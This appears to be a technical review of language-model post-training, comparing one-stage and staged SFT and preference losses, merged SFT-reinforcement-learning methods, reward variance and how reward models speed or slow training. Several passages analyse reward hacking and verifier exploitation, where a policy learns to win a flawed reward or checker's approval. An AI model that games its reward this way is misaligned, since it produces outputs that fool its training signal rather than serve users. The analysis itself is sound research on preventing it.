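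Besides ORPO, they tested Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), another one-stage loss from 2024. It uses the same odds but scores the two answers separately, with the alignment term −log σ(log odds_c) − log σ(−log odds_r). The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, and on ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard |
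|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| One-stage ASFT | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then full ASFT loss | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ORPO's alignment term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then ASFT's alignment term alone | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are below one point, so the gap between 14.8% and 24.1% is not noise. Adding an SFT stage while keeping the SFT term in the later loss did not raise the score, which was 13.4%. The score rose only when imitation ended before preference training began. A separate stage seems to help mainly because it lets the designer turn imitation off during preference training.

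Skipping imitation altogether doesn't work either. When Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the preference losses directly to the pretrained model, the results were much worse than with even a small amount of SFT first.

The experiment leaves some room for a better one-stage run. The best λ was 1, the largest value tested, so a heavier preference term might have done better. The best learning rate for one-stage ORPO was also twenty times the best one for the alignment term after SFT, which suggests that learning to answer and learning to rank answers need different step sizes. Step size can't fully explain the weaker one-stage result, though, because the run that kept the SFT term after an SFT stage also used a low learning rate and still reached only 13.4%.

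### Why the imitation term got in the way

Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that the alignment term already contains imitation, which makes the extra SFT term redundant. For ASFT the algebra is short. Since σ(log odds) = p and σ(−log odds) = 1 − p, the alignment term equals −log p_c − log(1 − p_r), and its first part is exactly the SFT loss. The full one-stage loss is then

L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) log p_c − λ log(1 − p_r).

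ORPO's alignment term is the same expression plus a correction:

−log p_c − log(1 − p_r) + log( p_c(1 − p_r) + p_r(1 − p_c) ).

Like DPO's loss, ORPO's alignment term can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the term drops from 0.51 to 0.32. The imitation inside ORPO's term therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely, so calling the separate SFT term redundant fits ASFT much better than ORPO. Yet ASFT gained only about two points from dropping the SFT term and adding a stage, while ORPO gained nine.

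The strength of the SFT term probably explains more. It raises the probability of the chosen answer with weight 1, however well the model already ranks the pair. The alignment term weakens as ranking improves, and δ is about 0.05 once the odds of the chosen answer are twenty times those of the rejected one. From then on, the SFT term dominates the combined loss and pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset. A model trained on those answers alone had a win rate of 6.7%.

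One-stage losses also usually lack DPO's temperature β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds by β inside the sigmoid. With a small β, the loss keeps training the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. When the gap in log-odds reaches 3, the gradient on a pair has fallen to about 9% of its value at a gap of zero if β = 1, but only to about 36% if β = 0.5.

Tuning the temperature β after an SFT stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO's alignment term and 8.3 for ASFT's. For a 3B model summarising Reddit posts, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. ASFT's gain on the summarisation task shows that a method can look much worse than it is when its loss is untuned. All of these runs had a separate SFT stage, so they don't show that tuning β would improve a one-stage run.

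Once every method had an SFT stage and a tuned β, most of the claimed differences between preference losses disappeared. The only one left at 8B was that all four losses that compare the two answers, including DPO and ORPO, beat all four that score each answer on its own, including ASFT. This would happen by chance in one of 70 random groupings. At 3B the groups overlapped. The proposed explanation is that separate scoring wastes capacity on raising and lowering the average score of a prompt's answers, which doesn't affect their ranking.

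The SFT stage can also be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, before applying each preference loss. The final models scored at least 95% as high with 5 to 10% of the set (roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations) as with all of it. Choosing one stage to avoid SFT therefore saves fairly little training.

### Forgetting between stages

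Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They define the best trade-off as the model that minimises

λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

for a chosen λ between 0 and 1, and they measure how far a trained model falls short of that minimum. For a simplified language model, whose scores for each answer are a linear function of its parameters, they prove that some datasets defeat sequential training. If the developer trains with DPO and then SFT, for equally many steps, the shortfall stays above a fixed constant however long both stages last.

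A long SFT stage carries the model close to the best point for SFT, wherever it started from. If that point is bad for preferences, the benefit of the earlier DPO stage is lost, and lengthening both stages only makes the model forget more thoroughly. The theorem shows that datasets with this problem exist, but not that they are typical. It also covers only DPO followed by SFT, which is the order a company uses when it fine-tunes an already aligned chat model on its own examples.

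Fernando and colleagues propose two alternatives that train on both goals in one run. At each step, ALRIGHT trains on a DPO batch with probability λ and on an SFT batch otherwise. The average step is the same as a step on the combined loss, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero at a rate of log T / √T over T steps. MAXRIGHT instead trains on whichever loss is further from its own best value, after weighting. This requires evaluating both losses, so to save compute, a variant compares them only every so many steps. If the checks are too far apart, training can swing back and forth between the two goals, as it did for a 1B model with 1,000 steps between checks.

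Plain mixing, in which every step uses both losses, took more than 50% longer to run than sequential training on the 1B model. ORPO avoids this extra time because its two terms use the same answer, but here the SFT examples came from a separate dataset and needed their own passes. ALRIGHT computes only one loss per step and took about as long as sequential training. It still needs a reference model because its preference loss is DPO.

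The Llama 3 8B experiments used preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and SFT examples from a set of instructions that GPT-4 had answered, with three weightings of the two goals. A GPT-4 judge preferred the models' answers to the dataset's own answers 57 to 66% of the time after sequential training, 82 to 88% after plain mixing, 86 to 88% after ALRIGHT and 84 to 87% after MAXRIGHT. The largest improvement over sequential training was 31 percentage points.

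The gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are much less convincing. ALRIGHT beat sequential training by up to 2.8 points but fell slightly behind it at one weighting, and MAXRIGHT fell behind it at another. The sequential win rate rose and then fell as the share of DPO increased, so some of these differences may be noise.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define success differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how highly a judge rated the final answers. Their SFT data were the chosen answers from the preference pairs, and once the model had learned to answer, it had no reason to keep imitating them closely, so it did no harm if the preference stage made those exact answers less likely. Fernando and colleagues counted any rise in the SFT loss as a failure, which is reasonable when the SFT examples teach something that the preference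 pairs don't. The order of the stages differs too. Finishing on preferences leaves the model adapted to the goal that the judge scores, while finishing on SFT pulls it away from that goal.

How much a later stage erases also depends on its method. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reviews a growing body of work in which reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and, among the policies that solve the new task, tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for models taken straight from pretraining. Reinforcement learning disturbed their general abilities least, while SFT usually damaged them. These results favour running SFT before reinforcement learning. They are less reassuring about a later stage that uses DPO on a fixed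 set of other models' answers.

### What developers publish

Nearly all recent open recipes use separate stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through a small SFT stage, reinforcement learning, a new SFT stage on the best of its own outputs, and reinforcement learning again. Alibaba's Qwen3 models went through a similar sequence, with SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that combined different abilities, and a final round of general reinforcement learning.

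Reports from autumn 2026 describe the same order. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, instruction-following and coding, each with its own settings. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a stronger teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. Its developers trained for only about one pass over each SFT dataset, partly to keep the model's answers varied.

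*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) gives a reason for using separate stages to train a model that writes long-term memories for AI agents. Reinforcement learning from a general instruction model wasted samples on malformed output, such as broken JSON or missing fields. Distillation alone taught the format but not which of many valid memories would prove useful. The developers therefore used distillation to teach the format, then reinforcement learning to teach the model to write useful memories.

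Some developers do put SFT after reinforcement learning, with precautions. *Limite 1B* (2026) used two short SFT stages after reinforcement learning and averaged the model's parameters from before and after SFT. This kept the new abilities without losing the sampling behaviour that reinforcement learning had taught.

Common practice is weak evidence about what works best, since a developer with a working pipeline has little reason to publish a one-stage alternative. Most of these recipes also rely on rewards from checkable tasks rather than on preference pairs. Still, they show that staged training remains workable for the most capable open models, and that developers treat forgetting as manageable.

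### Merging imitation with reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to merge the stages for several years. In *Intuitive Fine-Tuning*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2024) used only ordinary SFT examples but trained the model to continue from a blend of the target text and its own predictions, which gives it some practice at working from its own output. On several tasks, they reported results comparable to or better than those of SFT followed by preference training.

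Later work mostly combines SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning gives it no signal, but it can still learn from a worked solution. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) combine both in one objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the demonstrations. Its gradient is a reinforcement-learning term plus an SFT term, so they conclude that the two have no intrinsic conflict. This doesn't follow, because any two losses can be added, even if their gradients point in opposite directions. The paper's method, HPT, uses SFT on a problem when the model's own attempts fail and reinforcement learning otherwise. They report a gain of 7 points over their strongest baseline on AIME 2024, a set of competition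 problems.

Many of these gains turned out to depend on faulty baselines. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a developer kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory and split each batch into parts, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser. A second bug, in other software, gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. Together, the bugs lowered the average SFT score of a 7B model from 54.0 to 48.3. The merged methods ran on different software without the optimiser bug, so that bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. For SRFT, another merged method, the problem was instead an SFT baseline trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies.

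With the bugs fixed, the ordinary pipeline won on mathematics:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT (merged) | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT (merged) | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

The gap is widest for Llama, which was pretrained on much less mathematics. After SFT, it started reinforcement learning with about 60% of the available reward. Two merged methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. The Llama scores for SRFT and HPT come from the original papers, which used a different prompt format, so the exact margin is uncertain. Staging also took less computation. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the staged Qwen model scored 55.6 on mathematics using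 about half the computation of LUFFY, one of the merged methods.

Limozin and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out a merged stage after proper SFT. Newer methods have also addressed some of the weaknesses of merged training, and Chen and colleagues identify two. In the usual merged loss, the gradient from each token of a teacher's answer is proportional to the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of the gradient that SFT would give it. The model therefore learns least from the parts it doesn't know. Later, once the model can outperform the teacher, training on the teacher's answers limits its improvement.

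The OnePO method trains on unlikely teacher tokens roughly as strongly as SFT does, and drops a teacher's answer as soon as one of the model's own attempts scores at least as well. With 20,000 training samples, it scored 67.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, against 64.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone. In a separate test, all runs started from the same lightly fine-tuned model, and the run that dropped teacher answers ended well above the one that kept them. This fits the 13.4% result for ORPO, since imitation helped early but did harm when it never stopped.

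*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* computes an SFT update and a reinforcement-learning update in parallel from the same parameters and averages them. Among recipes with one worked solution per problem, including the standard pipeline, this one produced models that solved the largest share of problems in at least one of 32 attempts. It also avoided the loss of general ability that usually follows a separate SFT stage. *GAC* (2026) adjusts the mix of the two losses during the run. This adds less than 1% to the running time, and the reinforcement-learning loss fluctuated less than it did under three other mixing rules.

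Few of these methods have been tested on human-style preferences. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tests a merged loss, GRAO, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. It reports relative improvements of 17.65% over DPO and 5.18% over GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. But a reward model scored the answers, so the gains may include some over-optimisation. A checker for mathematics problems is far harder to exploit than a reward model, so a merged method that works with a checker may not work as well with a learned reward.

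### Which to choose

For a fixed set of preference pairs, the better default is a short SFT stage of perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 examples, followed by a stage whose loss compares the two answers in each pair. The second stage uses a tuned β and no full-strength SFT term. A small SFT term may still be worth keeping to limit over-optimisation, but the designer should show that it helps.

Combined training makes more sense when the SFT examples teach something that the final model needs but the preference data leave out. Safety demonstrations are a likely case. If refusals of dangerous requests appear only in the SFT data, a long preference stage about helpfulness could gradually weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Alternating SFT and preference batches, as ALRIGHT does, protects that tendency with little extra computation. A designer who prefers separate stages can mix some SFT examples into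 the preference stage.

For reinforcement learning, the choice should depend on how often the pretrained model succeeds. If it rarely earns any reward, SFT should come first, because the run would otherwise start where the reward gives little gradient. If it often succeeds, or if the designer can strengthen the teacher's signal early and remove it later, as OnePO does, a single run is reasonable to try.

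Plain ORPO remains an option for a small team that wants one simple run. In the controlled comparison, its win rate was more than double that of SFT on the same data, though a staged run did much better. Each of those training runs took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, so many teams can test both designs on their own data. For the one-stage run, it is worth trying values of λ above 1 and an imitation weight that falls during training. The staged run's SFT baseline is worth checking in a second training library.

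## Choosing a starting model and a reward that training can learn from

Policy-gradient training stalls when the model's answers to a prompt all score about the same, because the gradient is then close to zero. This can happen however accurate the reward is, and is especially likely when training starts from a pretrained model.

### The smallest example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The model assigns the good answer a score θ and the bad one a score of 0, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The good answer has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is also the expected reward. Its slope is

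dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. It is just as small at p = 0.99, but this does little harm because the model is already nearly always right.

The same expression gives the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. Here the mean is p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

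A small slope slows training more than it might seem, because the slope can't increase until p does. The table shows how long training takes to reach p = 0.5 if it follows the exact slope in small steps. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Starting p | Slope of expected reward | Time when training on the reward | Time when imitating the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 | 3.1 |
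| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Imitation raises log p, where p is the probability of the good answer. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which is largest when the good answer is rare. If the good answer becomes ten times rarer, reward training takes eight or nine times as long, while imitation takes only about two and a half more units of time.

When there are many possible answers, the slope for one answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. An excellent answer that the model almost never gives therefore contributes almost nothing to training.

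### Vanishing gradients in language models

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this. For any model that produces tokens through a softmax, the size of the gradient of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times the cube root of its reward variance. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how strongly the parameters affect the token scores. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient is zero whenever all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, whether they are mediocre or perfect.

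Three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning, contain many prompts for which the pretrained model's outputs all get about the same reward. One of these datasets is NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its outputs all got about the same low reward.

Poor exploration, where a model can't learn from good answers because it never samples them, doesn't explain the whole problem. The team tested this on small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. Reward training still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the flat examples, while SFT learned them quickly.

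On NarrativeQA, reward training alone reached an average reward of 0.10, and none of nine runs with a higher learning rate, more random sampling or a bonus for randomness did better. A run that began with SFT reached 0.54. A higher learning rate enlarges the steps from all prompts, so flat prompts still contribute a negligible share of each update.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

These early experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to RLHF, including the KL penalty, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the average reward variance under the starting policy. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The main step in the proof is to show that the gradient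 can't grow quickly, so if it starts small, it stays small for a while.

This is only a minimum. A thousandfold drop in variance makes training at least ten times slower, but in the two-answer example it makes training roughly a thousand times slower.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that puts a single good answer far above the rest and ranks almost everything else wrongly. This can happen when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. They also proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, since a model that separates one policy's answers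 well may barely separate another's. Both proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable score for every answer.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several rewards. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some sampled from the starting policy and some taken from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its rankings. All rewards were on a common scale.

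| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
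| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

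There are only six reward models, and the negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial one. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained models in the same order, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. The evidence that accuracy isn't enough comes from the artificial reward. The proxies' speed advantage was also temporary. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, and policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

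Low reward variance can limit how much training improves the model, as well as how quickly. Under the standard objective with a strong KL penalty, the best policy raises average reward by roughly the reward variance divided by β. With a variance of 0.01 and β = 0.2, that is a gain of about 0.05. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found that in small simulated problems, the gain over SFT from weighting answers by their reward also tracked the variance divided by the strength of the penalty.

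### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers written by other models. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies and found that the best one depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score, but its rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised the proxy reward most. The true reward did not rise with the proxy because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

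A good benchmark score for the reward model doesn't rule out collapse either. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that scored similarly on three benchmarks, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which ranking mistakes matter. If a bad answer scores too high but still below the policy's current average, training usually makes it less likely anyway, so the mistake is mostly harmless. An accuracy measure that ignores such mistakes usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did. Even so, across 13 reward models and four language models, its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

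Training can be slow even when the initial reward variance is high, because the variance may come from a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all others have reward −1. By the slope formula above, the mediocre answer's score initially rises about 89 times as fast as the best answer's. As the mediocre answer takes over, the best answer becomes even rarer and the landscape flattens. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low reward would avoid the delay, which is why they call some errors beneficial.

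This makes partial credit risky. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one if it earned half the reward for each, but learned both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases partial credit worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed, so a designer should check how often the starting model already satisfies each constraint.

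This check takes little compute for a reward model. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts rewards on a common scale by sampling 10 answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy and dividing the rewards by the standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. The total variance is then 1, and the average variance within a prompt is the share that training can use. If that share is small, the reward mostly separates easy prompts from hard ones. A judge can rank some of the same answers to measure the reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's own outputs. The best-of-n calibration described earlier won't reveal that a reward is too flat, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and works equally well when the gaps between them are tiny.

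### Faster learning and faster exploitation

Larger gaps between rewards speed up learning, but they also speed up learning from the reward's mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer and wrongly accepts some bad ones. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts the policy's answer. The log-odds of a wrongly accepted answer against a correct one change at the rate

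p(1 − p) × (leakage + bias).

Leakage measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. It can be negative, and learning the task then reduces exploitation. Bias is never negative and, all else equal, grows with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation.

Their formulas imply that the log-odds of acceptance also rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This factor cancels when one compares exploitation with progress, so a flat landscape delays exploitation only by delaying learning. If a designer compares two reward models after the same number of steps, the flatter one may look more robust simply because training has achieved less. Comparing them at the same proxy gain is fairer. The analysis assumes exact gradients and describes the policy at one moment, so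 it doesn't predict how a whole run will end.

With a learned reward, it also matters where the large gaps between rewards are. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a reward with large gaps between ordinary answers and small gaps between very high-scoring ones in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They subtract a reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer, then apply the sigmoid σ to the difference. The slope of σ is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and falls to 0.007 when the policy's answer scores 5 higher.

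Gemma 2 2B, trained with PPO on the raw reward, beat its SFT starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. With the sigmoid reward, it won 70.8%. Dividing the raw reward by its running standard deviation didn't help, with a win rate of 0.03%. A reward can therefore have large early gaps and still resist exploitation, at least in this setting.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate exploitation, because PPO uses a second network to predict rewards, and very large rewards made that network unstable. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no such network, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that stability accounts for much of the gain.

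### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model rarely answers the prompt, so training it on a reward often starts in a flat region of the objective. Razin's later talk, *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, describes SFT as a way to find a less flat starting point.

In a one-stage run, the imitation term can serve the same purpose. In the two-answer example with λ = 1, imitation pushes the good answer up with slope 1 − p, and the reward pushes it up with slope p(1 − p). Imitation is therefore a hundred times as strong as the reward at p = 0.01 and twice as strong at p = 0.5, so the run begins as SFT. Sampling and scoring answers during that period takes almost as much compute as it does later and contributes little, so it makes sense to switch the reward term on only once the model's answers begin to differ in reward.

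Direct preference losses avoid this flat region because the dataset supplies both answers. In the two-answer example, DPO's margin is β times the change in θ since the start of training, so the slope of the loss at the first step has size β/2 whether p is 0.5 or 0.0001. ORPO's alignment term is instead steepest when the model strongly prefers the rejected answer.

These losses flatten only once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, but prompts still differ in how much they contribute to training. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea of reward variance to DPO by examining how much preferences vary among pairs of answers to the same prompt.

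Gorbatovski and colleagues got poor results without SFT, which showed that a steep loss isn't enough to make the pretrained model a good starting point. Both answers in a pair may be so unlikely that changing which one is more likely hardly affects what the model writes. In a one-stage design, direct preference losses remove one obstacle, but the imitation term still has to teach the model to answer.

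### Remedies and what they cost

**A short SFT phase** is the best-supported remedy, and it needs few examples. Most of the work is writing or collecting good answers, and a designer can reduce it by doing so only for prompts where all of the starting model's answers score badly.

**Filtering prompts by difficulty** removes those that the model always or never gets right. *MMR1* (2025) selects prompts partly by reward variance, and proves that expected progress in a basic policy-gradient method has a lower bound proportional to that variance. The designer must sample several answers per prompt in advance and repeat this as the model improves. More seriously, filtering can remove the prompts that most need training. If a model complies with a dangerous request every time, all its answers get the same low safety reward and the filter drops the prompt. The model needs demonstrations of a good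 refusal for such prompts.

**Discarding groups with equal rewards** filters prompts during training. Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong checker, all G answers to a prompt get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on that prompt, and the update is then zero. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated that 44% of groups of 8 would have equal rewards, based on about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates.

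*DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, which have both right and wrong answers. It reached the same performance in fewer training steps, but this method requires more sampling. With groups of 8, getting one mixed group takes about 1.8 attempts at a 10% success rate and 13 at 1%. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many prompts as it needs and samples 16 answers to each. Larger groups also help, but Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 answers to get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, compared with 11 at a 50% success rate.

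Some methods make these groups usable instead. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stops sampling after the first correct answer and, if none appears, substitutes a correct answer from earlier in training. This doesn't help with a prompt the model has never solved. *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the known correct answer to groups that are entirely wrong, which is close to mixing in some SFT. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trains robot controllers, adds a quality score that separates attempts with the same outcome. This keeps every group useful but adds a second proxy that training can over-optimise.

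A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so the designer should discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold. This is especially important under GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by that standard deviation and so enlarges even meaningless differences.

**Rescaling the reward** takes almost no computation. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such scaling didn't change their results. GRPO's division rescales each prompt separately, which changes the balance between prompts. Bay and Yearick show that for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, it turns the slope p(1 − p) into √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with p = 0.01 then gets 20% of the update that an evenly split prompt gets, instead of 4%, and so does a prompt that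 the model has nearly mastered, with p = 0.99.

Yang and colleagues change the spacing of the rewards within each group. Their method makes the variance of the rewards as large as possible while preserving their average and order and staying within the original scale. If four equally likely answers score 0.60, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In tests on a Pythia model with two reward models, again using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, this method raised the true reward faster than ordinary GRPO. GRPO would cancel a uniform stretch of the rewards, so the benefit must come from the new spacing.

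In that example, the method widens the gap between the middle answers from 0.02 to 1. If the reward model can't reliably tell those two answers apart, the method treats noise as a clear preference. Yang and colleagues trained for only one pass over the prompts and left robustness to noisy rewards for later work, so their results don't show whether the faster start leads to earlier over-optimisation.

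## Checking what a preference loss does to good and bad answers

Most direct preference losses, including DPO, depend only on the margin, which is how much more likely the model makes the chosen answer than the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to give good answers. A designer has to check separately what happens to the chosen answers, the rejected answers, and the far larger number of answers that appear in no pair.

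### How the loss can improve while the model gets worse

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only training pair prefers a to b. The reference model gives a and b the same probability, so those terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

log(1 + (π(b) / π(a))^β).

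This formula doesn't contain π(c). Any policy that never gives answer b and sometimes gives answer a has the lowest possible loss:

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half a, half c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Almost always c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

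A policy that gives the worst answer half the time has a perfect loss and a lower true reward than the reference model. The KL penalty that DPO is derived from doesn't prevent this, because the loss contains the reference model's probabilities only for the two answers in the pair.

With larger datasets, many policies can also share the lowest loss, including some that favour answers nobody has compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that each pair constrains only one difference between two log-probabilities, and the possible answers vastly outnumber the pairs. In the paper's experiment with a small recurrent network trained on one preference between two sequences, all three direct losses tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

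The table shows which policies the loss allows, but not which one training reaches. If a, b and c each had their own adjustable score, a gradient step would raise the score of a, lower that of b by the same amount and leave that of c alone. From the reference model above, every such step makes a more likely and c less likely. But in a language model all answers share the same parameters, so a step meant for one pair also changes the scores of other answers.

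### When chosen and rejected answers move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call one consequence of this sharing gradient entanglement. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_r that of the rejected one. A DPO step changes the parameters by C(g_c − g_r), where C is a positive number. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change as follows:

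- chosen answer: C(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)
- rejected answer: C(g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)

The inner product g_c · g_r measures how much a step that raises one answer's probability also raises the other's. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin change of C|g_c − g_r|², which is never negative. But the chosen answer becomes more likely only if g_c · g_r is below |g_c|², and the rejected answer becomes less likely only if g_c · g_r is below |g_r|².

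Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. In units of C, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected answer's by −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8, but the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +2.4 and +0.6. The margin again grows by 1.8, but the rejected answer becomes more likely, which is a serious problem if the aim was to stop the model from giving it.

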